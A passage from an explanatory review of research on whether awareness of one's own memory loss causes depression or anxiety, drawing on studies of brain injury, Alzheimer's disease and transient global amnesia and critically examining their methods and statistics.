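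Some findings do not fit the usual pattern. *Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury* (2020) cites research in which more aware patients had lower depression ratings, higher self-esteem and better prospects of employment. People who were more independent also tended to be more aware, so a good recovery may have improved both awareness and mood. Fleming and colleagues mention a study in which Malec and Moessner found no relation between awareness and distress after a treatment programme that included awareness training.

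### Following the same people home

To find out whether people become more distressed as their awareness grows, researchers have to assess the same people more than once. Fleming and colleagues assessed 34 patients, mostly young men, in the week before they left a rehabilitation unit and again two months later. An interviewer scored each patient's awareness from 0 (intact) to 9 (severely impaired). The interview also covered insight, including what the deficits meant for daily life and whether the patient's goals were realistic.

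Awareness improved, with the average score falling from 4.9 to 3.0. Before discharge, 10 of the 34 patients had intact or mildly impaired awareness, and when the researchers interviewed 32 of them again, 23 did. Mood barely changed. Average anxiety rose from 5.6 to 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 21. Average depression rose from 14.9 to 16.8 on a scale of 0 to 60, but this rise was not statistically significant. Awareness was not significantly related to anxiety or depression at either assessment.

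This is good evidence that awareness can grow quickly without a large, immediate increase in distress, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. With about 30 people, a correlation has to be roughly 0.35 or stronger to be significant, which is about as strong as the relation in the larger Alzheimer's studies that found one. Fleming and colleagues also related awareness to mood separately at each assessment, which does not show whether mood worsened most in the patients whose awareness grew most.

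Two months may also be too short. The second assessment was only about four months after the injury on average, and Fleming and colleagues suggest that many patients may still have been optimistic about recovering. They cite work by Lezak and O'Brien in which anxiety and depression were highest between seven and twelve months after injury.

Geytenbeek, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *The occurrence of early impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, followed 81 adults for six months after they left hospital. At discharge 69% had impaired awareness. Six months later 54% of those still taking part did, although some of this drop could reflect who had left the study. More aware patients were more anxious at discharge, and more stressed at discharge and at three and six months. The researchers also measured depression, but in their summary they report no relation between it and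 awareness.

The more aware patients also had better psychosocial functioning at every assessment, and those with impaired awareness had poorer relationships at six months, even after adjustment for the severity of their injuries. If aware patients were stressed only because they had lost more, we would expect them to function worse. However, functioning well may itself be stressful, because someone who has gone back to work and is trying to keep up with colleagues has more to worry about than someone who stays at home.

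### Awareness or loss?

Depression after moderate to severe brain injury tends to go with reduced social activity, poorer functioning at work and changes in relationships, according to the review *Biopsychosocial factors of quality of life*. These losses could cause depression or result from it. Their effects are also difficult to separate from those of awareness, because people often learn about their deficits by failing at something. In a study by Dirette, reviewed by Fleming and colleagues, some patients said hospital staff had repeatedly told them about their deficits, but they only recognised them when they tried familiar tasks at home. Similarly, a man who returns to his old job and loses it within a week because of his poor memory becomes aware of the problem at the same time as he loses his income.

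One way to separate the two is to study people who have a serious disability but no brain injury. Fleming, Connell and colleagues (2002) compared 23 people with brain injuries and 13 with spinal cord injuries during their first two months at home. The people with spinal injuries were considerably more aware of their problems. Distress rose in both groups, but the increase was significant only in the spinal group. Going home with a disability can therefore upset people who were already largely aware of their problems. But awareness also increased somewhat in the spinal group, so the comparison doesn't rule out awareness as a cause of distress.

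In 2007, Malec, Testa and colleagues compared people with mild brain injuries, people with moderate to severe ones and people with orthopaedic injuries such as broken bones. The three groups had similar rates of depression. Social support, education and earlier psychiatric problems explained only a small part of the differences between individuals. Patients' own ratings of their impairment at discharge were the strongest predictor of depression, both early and late. Patients with impaired awareness reported fewer depressive symptoms, but self-rated impairment was still strongly related to depression when the researchers excluded these patients.

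This suggests that people's beliefs about their impairment affect their mood more than the presence of a brain injury does. But Malec and colleagues used parts of the same questionnaire to measure both impairment and depression, and a depressed person may exaggerate their impairment. Malec and colleagues also describe focusing on impairment as a central feature of depression, so this focus could be a symptom as much as a cause.

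Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*, tried to separate awareness from disability more directly. They studied 60 patients in Rome, a third with traumatic injuries and most of the others with strokes or haemorrhages. Patients and relatives completed the same 13-item questionnaire about the patient's abilities, and the researchers used the difference between the two scores to decide which patients were aware. They then divided the aware patients by level of disability.

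| Average | Unaware (17 people) | Aware, no to moderate disability (28) | Aware, more severe disability (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since injury | 168 | 167 | 174 |
| Depression (0–63) | 6.6 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Anxiety at the time (20–80) | 32.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| Anxiety in general (20–80) | 32.4 | 40.9 | 44.7 |

The average time since injury was almost the same in all three groups, so time alone cannot explain why the aware patients were more distressed. Severe disability cannot explain it either, at least for anxiety, because the aware patients with less disability were also more anxious in general than the unaware patients.

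Their higher depression score is less certain. Bandiera and colleagues report it as significant at p = 0.045, but their figures match a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which is not significant. The average scores were also low in all three groups, falling in the minimal range for depression in the unaware group and the mild range in both aware groups.

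Disability seems to be related to distress separately from awareness. Among the aware patients, the more disabled were more anxious at the time of testing and had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though they were not significantly more depressed. We would expect this if people are upset both by knowing about their losses and by how much they have lost. Bandiera and colleagues did not divide the unaware patients by disability, so we can't tell from their study whether people with severe disabilities and little awareness of them are calm.

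Another problem is that five of the questionnaire's 13 items concern emotions. A patient who is already upset may rate himself as bad at handling his feelings and so look more aware.

### Feeling calm and reporting it

Unaware patients might also score low on distress because they have trouble recognising or describing how they feel. Bivona, Costa and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, apathy and impaired self-awareness following severe traumatic brain injury*, examined 30 patients, six of whom were severely unaware. These six were less depressed and anxious than the others but had more difficulty describing their emotions. They also tended to show more apathy, a loss of motivation and emotional responsiveness that differs from low mood. An apathetic person may not be upset by bad news even if they understand it.

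Bandiera's study, which involved some of the same researchers, found no difference in apathy between aware and unaware patients. The 2019 study measured apathy by asking relatives, while the 2025 study used a clinician's interview. The earlier sample included only six severely unaware people, so it is hard to say whether apathy explains much of their calm.

Bandiera and colleagues also asked patients how worried they were about each ability, and compared their answers with relatives' ratings of how well the patients were doing. By this measure, unaware patients were much less concerned than their condition seemed to warrant. But so were at least eight of the 15 aware patients with more severe disability, the most anxious group in the study. The threshold for being "unconcerned" therefore seems too low to identify people who are really calm. Low ratings from a relative also make a patient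 more likely to be classed as unconcerned, and they make the patient look less aware as well.

Denial could also produce low awareness and low distress together. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, argue that most studies of awareness after brain injury have not considered denial as a way of coping. Someone in denial stays calm by avoiding knowledge of the impairment, but may score much the same on awareness and mood as someone with anosognosia, who lacks that knowledge.

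### Awareness of memory loss itself

Much of this research provides little evidence about memory in particular. Only three of the 13 items in Bandiera's questionnaire concern thinking of any kind, and Godfrey and colleagues studied awareness of behaviour. A man could be well aware of his bad temper, and upset about it, without realising how much he forgets.

Boake and colleagues (1995), in *Awareness of memory loss after severe closed-head injury*, gave memory tests to 48 patients and asked them how often they forgot things in everyday life. They measured awareness by the correlation between test scores and reported forgetting. This correlation describes the whole group, so it can't be used to tell whether the more aware patients were also more distressed. Boake and colleagues treated some patients' answers as invalid because those patients reported atypical kinds of memory failure. These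 patients did worse on the memory tests, which suggests that people can have a bad memory and complain about it, yet describe its failures inaccurately.

Memory complaints may also partly reflect low mood, as they seem to in mild cognitive impairment. MSKTC, an American centre that summarises brain-injury research for the public, describes a study that analysed depression and self-awareness together and found that people with more depressive symptoms reported worse memory and a lower quality of life.

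### Lasting amnesia

Few studies, if any, measure both awareness and mood in a sizeable group of people with lasting amnesia. Such people are rare, and researchers usually study them a few at a time. A.B.'s comparison group, for example, had only nine patients. In a group that small, awareness and depression would have to correlate at about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a study could miss even a fairly strong relation.

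Many patients with Korsakoff's syndrome lack insight into their memory loss, and clinicians often describe them as apathetic. This is consistent with the claim that people are distressed by memory loss only if they know about it, but the frontal-lobe damage that probably makes these patients less aware may also make them less easily upset. If so, a calm patient might not become distressed on learning of the loss. Measuring mood before and after patients become more aware, as some of Talland's did, could be a good test of the claim.

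The evidence on awareness after encephalitis is clearer than the evidence on mood. Rose and Symonds's four patients clearly knew about their memory loss, but their descriptions of it cannot replace measurements of anxiety or depression. Damage to the amygdala could make even those measurements hard to interpret.

People with hippocampal damage are the most relevant group, because their other mental abilities are often largely intact. Those without frontal damage are probably aware of their amnesia, which could explain why the group seems to score higher on measures of anxiety and depression. But the hippocampus also helps regulate the body's response to stress, so damage to it might make people anxious even if they didn't know their memory was poor.

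To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare people with similar hippocampal damage who are aware of their memory loss with those who are not. The unaware group would be hard to recruit and its results hard to interpret, because many in it would probably also have frontal damage, which could affect their mood directly.

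## Does knowing cause the distress?

In Alzheimer's disease and after brain injury, people who are more aware of their problems tend to be more depressed. The awareness could be causing the depression. For example, a woman who realises that her memory is failing might think about what she will lose and become depressed or anxious.

But the low mood may come first. Depressed people often judge themselves harshly, so they may rate their memory lower than a cheerful person with an equally bad memory would, and on most scales this makes them look more aware. Alternatively, brain damage may affect awareness and mood separately. If it both stops patients noticing their mistakes and dulls their emotions, they will be calm, and would stay fairly calm even if someone convinced them that their memory was failing. Unaware patients may also be as unhappy as anyone else but not report it, because whatever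 keeps them from recognising their forgetfulness also keeps them from recognising their moods.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Patients learn more about their memory loss | Patients' low mood lifts | Someone else rates patients' mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing causes distress | They become more distressed | They still know about the loss | Aware patients still seem more depressed |
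| Low mood makes people judge their memory harshly | Their mood stays the same | They rate their memory more favourably | Aware patients still seem more depressed |
| The same damage removes awareness and emotion | Their mood hardly changes | Their awareness stays the same | Aware patients still seem more depressed |
| Unaware people under-report low mood | Their mood stays the same | Their awareness stays the same | The difference shrinks or disappears |

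More than one of the four explanations can be true, even of the same patient. Most studies measure awareness and mood only once and rely on patients' own answers, so their results are consistent with all four.

### Measuring awareness and mood at the same time

In *Examining the Pathways between Self-Awareness and Well-Being in Mild-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (2015), Cines, Farrell and colleagues studied 104 people without clinical depression. They rated each person's awareness of their memory loss and gave them questionnaires about mood and quality of life. People who were more aware had lower moods. Gallingani and colleagues describe the study as showing that depression can both predict anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment) and be predicted by it, which makes it sound as if each causes the other.

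In statistics, "predict" only means that knowing one measurement helps you guess the other. People carrying umbrellas are more likely to have wet shoes, so umbrellas predict wet shoes and wet shoes predict umbrellas, but rain causes both. If researchers measure two things on the same day and find them related, each will always predict the other.

Cines and colleagues also used mediation analysis to test whether any of three factors explained the relation between awareness and low mood: psychological distress, the severity of the memory loss, and a tendency to rate oneself negatively. None of them did. If people became depressed because their memory loss upset them, we might expect distress to explain some of the relation. If gloomy people were just judging themselves harshly, we would expect negative self-ratings to explain some of it. Cines and colleagues conclude that low mood does not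 appear to be a direct psychological reaction to awareness of memory loss.

The data don't support a conclusion this strong, because mediation analysis can't establish what causes what when everyone is assessed only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that awareness and distress correlate at 0.5, distress and low mood correlate at 0.6, and distress fully explains the relation between awareness and low mood. Awareness and low mood will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. We would see these correlations if awareness caused distress and distress caused low mood. We would also see them if low mood caused distress and distress made people more attentive to their failings, or if some people were easily distressed to begin with and this caused both their awareness and their low mood. The analysis would report full mediation in all three cases.

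A negative result is also hard to interpret. An indirect effect is the product of two relations, so it is often small. Two correlations of 0.3 give an indirect effect of 0.09, which could easily go undetected in a study of 104 people. Cines and colleagues also studied only people without clinical depression, so their sample would have left out anyone who had become severely depressed from knowing about their memory loss.

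A better study would measure awareness first and mood some months later. Gallingani and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing a study of 107 people as longitudinal, with awareness at the start predicting later depression and anxiety. *Insight in Alzheimer's disease and its relation to psychiatric and behavioral disturbances* (Horning, Melrose and Sultzer, 2013) reports regression analyses that adjust for cognitive ability, and it describes no follow-up. Azocar and colleagues also list the study as cross-sectional, meaning that it assessed everyone at a single time. Gallingani and colleagues may have read "predict" in its everyday sense of forecasting, rather than its statistical sense of association.

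The relation that Horning and colleagues found was also weak. Judging by the test statistics that Azocar and colleagues reproduce, insight explained roughly 5% of the variation in depressed mood, and slightly less of the variation in anxiety, after adjusting for cognitive ability. Insight, depressed mood and anxiety were all scored on the same clinical rating scale, with a single item for insight. Patients who talked freely about their troubles may therefore have scored higher on all three than patients who said little.

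Studies that followed people over time give little support to the idea that awareness causes depression. In van Vliet's study, awareness at the start did not predict new depressive symptoms over the next year. Sousa and colleagues assessed 69 people with mild Alzheimer's disease twice and found no significant relation between awareness and depression either time. In a three-year study by Vogel and colleagues, awareness tended to fall as symptoms such as depression and apathy increased. If awareness were the main cause of depression, we would expect depression to ease as awareness faded. But the disease was also progressing, which may have made people both more depressed and less aware.

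### When low mood comes first

Depression can affect how people rate their memory. Among older people without dementia, those with more depressive symptoms rate their memory lower even after researchers adjust for test scores, and hopelessness and low self-esteem seem to be part of the reason. In Lehrner's study, people who complained more than their test scores warranted were more depressed, both among healthy controls and among people with mild cognitive impairment.

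The IDEAL study of people with dementia fits this explanation too. Alexander and colleagues found that psychological and social factors predicted awareness better than cognitive or everyday abilities did. People with high awareness were less optimistic than those with low awareness, and had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their ability to manage. People with a low opinion of themselves may be more willing to accept that they have dementia and that it will get worse. But a diagnosis might also make someone less optimistic and less confident, so this result doesn't show which came first.

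However, low mood is probably not the main reason people with early Alzheimer's changes complain about their memory. *Actual memory as a mediator of the amyloid subject cognitive decline relationship* (2019) examined why people with more amyloid in their brains complain more. They appeared to complain more because their memory was worse and had declined more. Depression and anxiety did not explain the link. The study examined only the link between amyloid and complaints, so depressed people may still complain more than others with equally good memories. But the findings suggest that many people who say their memory is getting worse have noticed a real change.

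A more direct test would be to treat depression in people with memory loss and see whether they then rate their memory more favourably while their test scores stay the same. If they did, some of what researchers had measured as awareness before the treatment would have been pessimism. The result could also help therapists, because a patient who underestimates his memory needs a different conversation from one who judges it correctly and is grieving.

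### Apathy and shared brain damage

Unaware patients are often apathetic. In most of the high-quality studies that Azocar and colleagues reviewed, less aware patients were less depressed and anxious but more apathetic. In Jacus's study of 40 people, those with poorer awareness had about nine times the odds of high apathy, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40. In some studies, poor awareness was related only to apathy. Spalletta and colleagues, who studied 103 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, and Mak and colleagues, who studied 36, found that less aware people were more apathetic but no less depressed.

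The anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people detect their errors, may be involved in both unawareness and apathy, since damage to it is also associated with apathy. Gallingani and colleagues describe a theory in which apathy makes people unaware because they don't notice mistakes that have no emotional effect on them. Fischer, Dourado and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Modelling the impact of functionality, cognition, and mood state on awareness* that people who have lost the motivation to do things also rarely find out what they can no longer do. For example, a man who has stopped cooking, driving and seeing his friends may go weeks without an obvious memory failure.

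Apathy may not fully explain why unaware patients are calm, because it often seems to develop after they become unaware. *Anosognosia Is a Significant Predictor of Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* is a longitudinal study that began with 213 patients, and those who were unaware at the start tended to be more apathetic at follow-up. Wang and colleagues followed 237 people with mild cognitive impairment and found that apathy began earlier in those who were unaware. Starkstein and colleagues have suggested that damage to the frontal lobes first reduces awareness and then, as it spreads, produces apathy. On that account, some patients go through a period when they are unaware of their memory loss but still capable of being upset by it. Apathy would not explain their calm during this period, and an obvious alternative is that they do not know about the loss.

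Depression also seems to be related to awareness separately from apathy. In Starkstein's study of 170 people, both lower depression and higher apathy predicted unawareness of cognitive problems. In Chen's study of 55 patients, those who were less aware of their memory problems were less depressed, but Azocar and colleagues report no significant relation between awareness of memory problems and apathy. The link with depression is more convincing because apathy should partly conceal it. Depression questionnaires often ask about loss of interest and energy, which apathetic people also report, so apathy should make unaware patients look *more* depressed.

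Apathy therefore probably explains why some unaware patients are calm, especially later in the disease, but probably not the whole difference in mood. The right test would compare aware and unaware patients who are equally apathetic. If both groups had normal emotional responses, blunted emotions could not explain any remaining difference in mood.

### When someone else rates the mood

If unaware patients under-report their low mood, the relation between awareness and depression should weaken or disappear when researchers ask a relative about the patient's mood instead. In Verhülsdonk's study the relation reversed, with informants reporting more depression in the less aware patients.

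In a larger test, Fischer and colleagues analysed data from 257 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease in Rio de Janeiro and their family caregivers. The caregivers reported on the patients' mood and everyday abilities. Patients and caregivers also answered the same 30 questions about the patient's condition, and each disagreement counted as one point of unawareness. The researchers compared several models of how mood, cognitive ability and everyday functioning might affect awareness.

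In the best-fitting model, mood had no direct effect on awareness. It had a small indirect effect in the opposite direction to the usual finding, because more depressed patients functioned worse in daily life, and those who functioned worse were less aware. A depression score one standard deviation above average predicted an unawareness score only 0.08 standard deviations above average.

Fischer and colleagues did not directly test whether knowing causes distress, because none of their models included an effect of awareness on mood. But the relation they found between awareness and mood was so small that it left little for such an effect to explain. They also excluded people with diagnosed depression, and the average depression score was low. Caregivers contributed to every score except the cognitive test, so their own exhaustion could have affected several scores at once.

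This study may also resolve the two reviews' disagreement about Lacerda's result, a positive correlation of 0.27. Lacerda used the same questionnaire as Fischer, on which a high score means *low* awareness. If Lacerda scored it in the usual way, the less aware patients were more depressed, as Gallingani and colleagues say. But Lacerda and Fischer worked with some of the same researchers, so their samples may overlap, and it is safer not to count the two results as independent.

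Under-reporting can't explain all of the relation, because caregivers also reported more depression in aware patients, both in van Vliet's study and in a study of 36 people by Seltzer and colleagues. But under-reporting may well inflate the relation in studies that rely on patients' questionnaires.

People can also lose awareness of their deficits and still know how they feel. Dourado, Engelhardt and colleagues (2009), in *Emotional responses to awareness of deficits in Alzheimer’s disease*, assessed 52 patients with their caregivers. About half of the patients with mild disease had well-preserved awareness of their cognitive deficits, compared with only 17% of those with moderate disease. About two thirds of all patients were aware of their emotional responses to their condition, with no difference between the two stages. When asked about their anger, sadness or anxiety, patients most often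 said it came from no longer being able to say or do things correctly. This is some of the most direct evidence that failing abilities upset people, but it comes from a short conference abstract, and people's explanations of their own feelings can be wrong.

### Changing what people know

A better test of whether knowing causes distress is to change what people know while their memory stays the same. In 2013, Schmidt and colleagues did something close to this in a randomised trial of 54 people with traumatic brain injuries and impaired awareness. All of them prepared meals on several occasions. One group watched a video of themselves cooking and discussed it with a therapist, another only discussed the task, and the third received no such feedback. The people who watched the video became better at recognising their own errors but did not become more distressed.

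Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, earlier depression and the extent of brain damage are unlikely to explain the result. But the participants received fairly mild news, and a therapist helped them make sense of it. Someone can accept that he left the stove on without concluding that he will never work again. The trial shows that therapists can correct people's views of their own performance without upsetting them much. This is useful for rehabilitation, but it leaves open how people react when they first understand that they have a severe and permanent memory loss.

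A dementia diagnosis is more serious news. In 2008, Carpenter and colleagues reported on the depression and anxiety of 90 people, measured before they learned the results of a dementia assessment and again a few days afterwards. Depression did not change significantly, even among those diagnosed with dementia, and anxiety fell in most groups. This is strong evidence that the news does not usually devastate people.

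Most of these people must already have suspected that something was wrong, or they would not have gone for an assessment. The diagnosis told them why they were forgetting things, and perhaps what would happen next, but not that they were forgetting. So the study tests the effect of greater insight on people who are already partly aware. They may have been anxious mainly because they did not know what was wrong, so even a bad answer could be a relief. A few days is also too short to detect a depression that develops over months.

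Average scores can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100 people complete a 15-point depression scale before and after a diagnosis. Sixty are slightly relieved and score one point lower, thirty do not change, and ten score six points higher. The changes add up to −60 + 0 + 60 = 0, so the average stays the same even though one person in ten is much worse. Researchers therefore have to report how many people got worse as well as the average change.

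Suicide records suggest that such a minority exists. In a 2022 analysis of health records from almost 600,000 people in England, Alothman and colleagues found that people with a dementia diagnosis were, overall, no more likely than others to have died by suicide. But the odds were nearly three times as high for people diagnosed before age 65, and about two and a half times as high in the first three months after diagnosis. Suicide is so rare that even a large relative increase would not noticeably change a group's average depression score.

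Memory usually fails over years, so memory loss alone would not readily explain why these deaths are concentrated soon after diagnosis. A crisis, such as losing a job, could have both prompted the assessment and contributed to the suicide, so the records do not prove that the news was the cause. They are still a good reason to offer support soon after a diagnosis, particularly to younger people. The pattern by age also fits van Vliet's finding that awareness was more strongly associated with depression in people who developed Alzheimer's disease early.

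### What makes the knowledge easier to live with

If knowing can cause distress but often doesn't, something else must affect how people respond. In *Awareness of dementia and coping to preserve quality of life*, Thorsen, Dourado and Johannessen (2020) followed ten people in Norway who had developed dementia before the age of 65 and lived alone. The same researcher interviewed them every six months for up to five years, for a total of 68 interviews. Four were still taking part at the tenth interview.

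One of them, whom the researchers call Anne, had worked for more than 30 years as a director of a commercial firm. She had noticed that she was forgetting things and had become frightened of ordinary tasks such as taking the train to the airport. Before the diagnosis, she often burst into anger because she did not know what was wrong, but she assumed doctors could fix it. She had planned to work for almost another 20 years, and learning that she had Alzheimer's disease was a terrible shock.

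Over the following interviews she became increasingly depressed. She stayed at home, slept much of the day and had panic attacks. She went once to a support group, where she met people whose dementia was worse than hers, and was miserable for days afterwards. But she was relieved when a specialist said in a lecture that people live with dementia for eight years on average, because she had found it terrible not to know how much time she had.

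By the sixth interview Anne had moved to a flat in a supported-living complex, with staff available to help. Her mood had changed completely. She was decorating, going to concerts with friends and planning to travel to Africa with her daughter. She said she was thriving, "although I sense that I have deteriorated". At the last interview her depression, anxiety and panic had gone, but she still talked about her decline and was tired of being ill.

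Thorsen and colleagues write that Anne's awareness of the disease was reduced after the move. Her own words suggest that she knew about it as well as before but thought about it less. If this is right, her distress depended on loneliness, fear and empty days as much as on knowing about the disease. Her case can't prove this, because her distress might have eased without the move, and she had also avoided the dementia team, who made her feel worse. But an improvement in memory can't explain the change, since she noticed her memory getting worse.

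Other participants coped by giving the disease as little attention as possible. One man, Arne, repeatedly said that he had no memory problems and no reason to complain. He told the interviewer that thinking about an illness makes people sicker, which suggests he was avoiding the subject, though he may also have had anosognosia. Thorsen and colleagues interpret unawareness like his mostly as a strategy for protecting quality of life. However, their interpretation relies on what people chose to tell an interviewer, and a person who never mentions dementia may be avoiding the thought or may be unaware of the condition.

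Several people found explanations that made their forgetfulness seem more normal. One woman's son told her she was just old. A man who had been upset about losing his job felt better when his friends began to retire, because his life was now like theirs. These explanations made forgetting less of a threat to their sense of who they were, even though their memory stayed the same.

One woman had been lonely at home and then enjoyed the social life of her nursing home. When her dementia progressed and she could no longer take part in gatherings, she felt neglected by the staff and was often thinking about the disease again. Loneliness seems to have made her more conscious of the dementia, rather than that awareness making her lonely.

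## Distress without knowledge, and knowledge without distress

Some people with amnesia seem frightened by a memory loss they have not recognised, while others with normal emotions seem to know about theirs and stay calm. Distress therefore does not seem to depend simply on awareness of the loss, although some of these people know more, or less, than they first appear to.

The best candidates for distress without knowledge are people having an attack of *transient global amnesia*. Sander, Bartsch and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, describe it as a sudden amnesia that lasts six to eight hours on average and at most 24. Most patients are between 50 and 70. During an attack they retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, and they often cannot recall the hours or days before it began. They still know who they are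 and can cook a meal or drive a car, but they look perplexed and troubled and keep asking the same questions. Their memory then recovers, apart from a permanent gap of several hours.

For example, a man having an attack might ask his wife why they are at her sister's house. She tells him they came for lunch. Two minutes later he has forgotten both her answer and his question, so he asks again. He is puzzled because he can tell that he doesn't know why he is there, but he can't tell that he keeps forgetting the answer because he doesn't remember hearing it.

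### Mood during an attack

In 2008, Noël and colleagues reported on 35 people who had come to the emergency department of Caen University Hospital in France. They examined 17 in the acute phase, on average about five hours after the attack began. The other 18 were recovering and still had memory problems, but were no longer disoriented or repeating questions. The controls were 26 healthy people of similar age.

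| Average score | Acute phase (17 people) | Recovering (18) | Controls (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the time (20–80) | 59.3 | 51.4 | 44.7 |
| Depressed mood at the time (0–56) | 23.9 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Anxiety in general (20–80) | 44.2 | 50.0 | 46.3 |

On the mood scale, relaxed people typically score about 12, worried people about 19 and utterly depressed people about 34. The acute patients were therefore in a distinctly low mood, but far from utterly depressed. Their mood and their anxiety at the time differed significantly from the controls', but their general tendency to be anxious and their scores on a questionnaire about depression before the attack did not. This suggests that the attack upset them, and that they were not just anxious people to begin with.

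Only 10 of the acute patients, 12 of the recovering patients and 15 of the controls completed the anxiety scale, fewer than the table suggests. The patients' true average could be higher or lower than reported, depending on whether the most frightened or the calmest patients were missing. The patients also answered the questions about their general anxiety and earlier mood on the day after the attack, so the experience may have affected how they described themselves.

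Mood seems to improve as memory returns, but the evidence for this is weaker because the acute and recovering groups consisted of different people and their scores did not differ significantly. Noël and colleagues also found that patients in a lower mood recognised fewer words on a memory test (correlations of about −0.4), and suggest that low mood made their memory worse. However, more severe amnesia might equally have lowered their mood. The researchers also combined the two groups for this analysis. Because the acute patients had both worse memory and lower mood than the recovering ones, this could produce a correlation even if memory and mood were unrelated within each group.

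### What patients know during an attack

In *Awareness of disease state without explicit knowledge of memory failure*, Hainselin and colleagues (2012) investigated whether these patients knew why they were upset. They compared 20 patients in the acute phase, 16 who were recovering, 16 on the day after the attack and 14 healthy controls. They asked the patients directly about memory problems, had them rate their own memory, and gave them questionnaires about worry, anxiety and depression.

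The acute patients knew that they were ill but could not identify what was wrong, and they overestimated how well they would do on memory tests. They were also more worried and anxious than the controls, and their mood was lower. Their limited awareness does not fit easily with McGlynn and Schacter's 1989 review, which described patients as aware of their amnesia during an attack. Perhaps doctors had taken worried questions about the date as evidence that patients knew their memory was failing.

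These cases come close to refuting the claim that people must know they have amnesia to be distressed by it. Amnesia had made these people anxious without their recognising it, though they did notice some of its effects. The man at his sister-in-law's house knows that he cannot account for his morning, which is alarming whether or not he concludes that his memory has failed.

A defender of the claim could therefore call this distress from partial knowledge. That reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that people suffer because they know their memory has failed with the less specific claim that they suffer because they sense something is wrong. Hainselin's results count against the first claim but not the second, since the acute patients sensed that they were ill.

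*Self-awareness in Transient Global Amnesia* (2021) reports that self-awareness in 27 patients varied with the stage of the attack. However, its questionnaires measured how much people focus on themselves and on the image they present, not whether they recognise a memory problem.

One patient's experience suggests that knowing more can make an attack less frightening. *Two attacks of transient global amnesia within a year* (Schakelaar, 2009) includes a 54-year-old man's account of his attacks. During the first, he was alone at home and wandered from room to room for what he thinks was about three hours, only slowly realising that something was wrong. The second came at his office and lasted about twenty minutes. He recognised it at once and remembered being told after the first that it was nothing serious. He told a colleague he had some minor problems with his memory, asked to postpone their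 meeting, and was less worried than before.

He therefore knew more about his memory loss the second time and was calmer. The second attack was also much shorter, which may be why he worried less. He points out that his own memory of it is unreliable, because a colleague told him afterwards that he had repeated the story of his lost sense of time several times. The case illustrates that knowing about memory loss includes knowing whether it will last. People who learn that they have Alzheimer's disease don't have the reassurance that their memory loss will pass.

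### Stress before the attack

The distress might also have started before the amnesia. Döhring, Schmuck and Bartsch (2014), in *Stress-related factors in the emergence of transient global amnesia with hippocampal lesions*, recorded what had happened to 113 patients just before their attacks. Twenty-four of them (21%) had experienced an emotional event, such as a marital quarrel, a son's operation or a first meeting with a new grandchild. Someone who has just had a terrible quarrel would probably be upset even without amnesia.

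Döhring and colleagues found no relation between emotional triggers and agitation during the attack. If stress beforehand explained the distress, patients with an emotional trigger should have been more agitated. About 35% of the patients were restless or concerned, 18% were lethargic or unusually quiet, 11% behaved normally, and most of the rest did not fit these descriptions. Relatives and a researcher made these judgements by watching the patients, and a quiet patient can be terrified, so they may have missed a real relation.

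In Noël's study, only four of the 17 acute patients had experienced a stressful event before the attack, but some of the other 13 must also have been in a low mood. The acute patients averaged 23.9 on the mood scale, and the controls averaged 10.8. If the 13 had felt no worse than the controls, the other four would have needed an average of about 66, and the maximum score is 56.

Longer-lasting pressure is harder to rule out. *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* (Becquet, Cogez and colleagues, 2021) notes that patients often report family or professional problems in the period before an attack. In Noël's sample, 16 of the 35 patients scored high on general anxiety, although the patients' average was no higher than that of the healthy controls. Being in an emergency department with worried relatives would also make many people anxious, and the controls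 were not in that situation.

The attack may also disturb mood directly. Noël and colleagues point out that the amygdala or parts of the frontal lobes, as well as the hippocampus, are often less active during an attack. If this causes the fear, a patient would be afraid even if he noticed nothing wrong, and might then look for something to be afraid of.

Doctors could test where the anxiety comes from by telling some patients, during the attack, that their memory loss is temporary and harmless. They would need to rate the patients' anxiety within a minute or so, before the patients forgot the explanation. If the anxiety comes from not understanding the situation, it should drop each time a patient hears the explanation and rise again once he forgets it. If it comes straight from the amygdala, it should change much less. Noël and colleagues recommend reassuring patients in this way but did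 not measure whether it worked.

### Sadness that outlasts the memory of its cause

People with amnesia can also be sad without knowing why. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed emotional film clips to people with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the study had five patients and five healthy people for comparison. On one day the clips were sad, including a funeral and a scene about dementia, and on another they were funny, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*.

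Five to ten minutes after the clips, the participants took a test on what they had seen. The healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, some of whom remembered nothing. All the participants rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, after the memory test and about half an hour later. All five patients still felt the emotion after their memory of the clips had faded. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and later could not recall a single detail, but remained sad for well over half an hour.

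Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, repeated the experiment with 17 people who had probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. The patients remembered little of the films, but their sadness lasted more than 30 minutes. Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four of them could not recall any details of the films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour after the film.

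Videnscenter for Demens' Danish summary of the study, *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, classes the patients' disease as "very mild" in ten cases and "mild" in seven. The result may therefore not apply to people with more advanced dementia, whose emotions may be duller. But two experiments on patients with different causes of memory loss gave the same result, which makes it fairly convincing despite the small samples.

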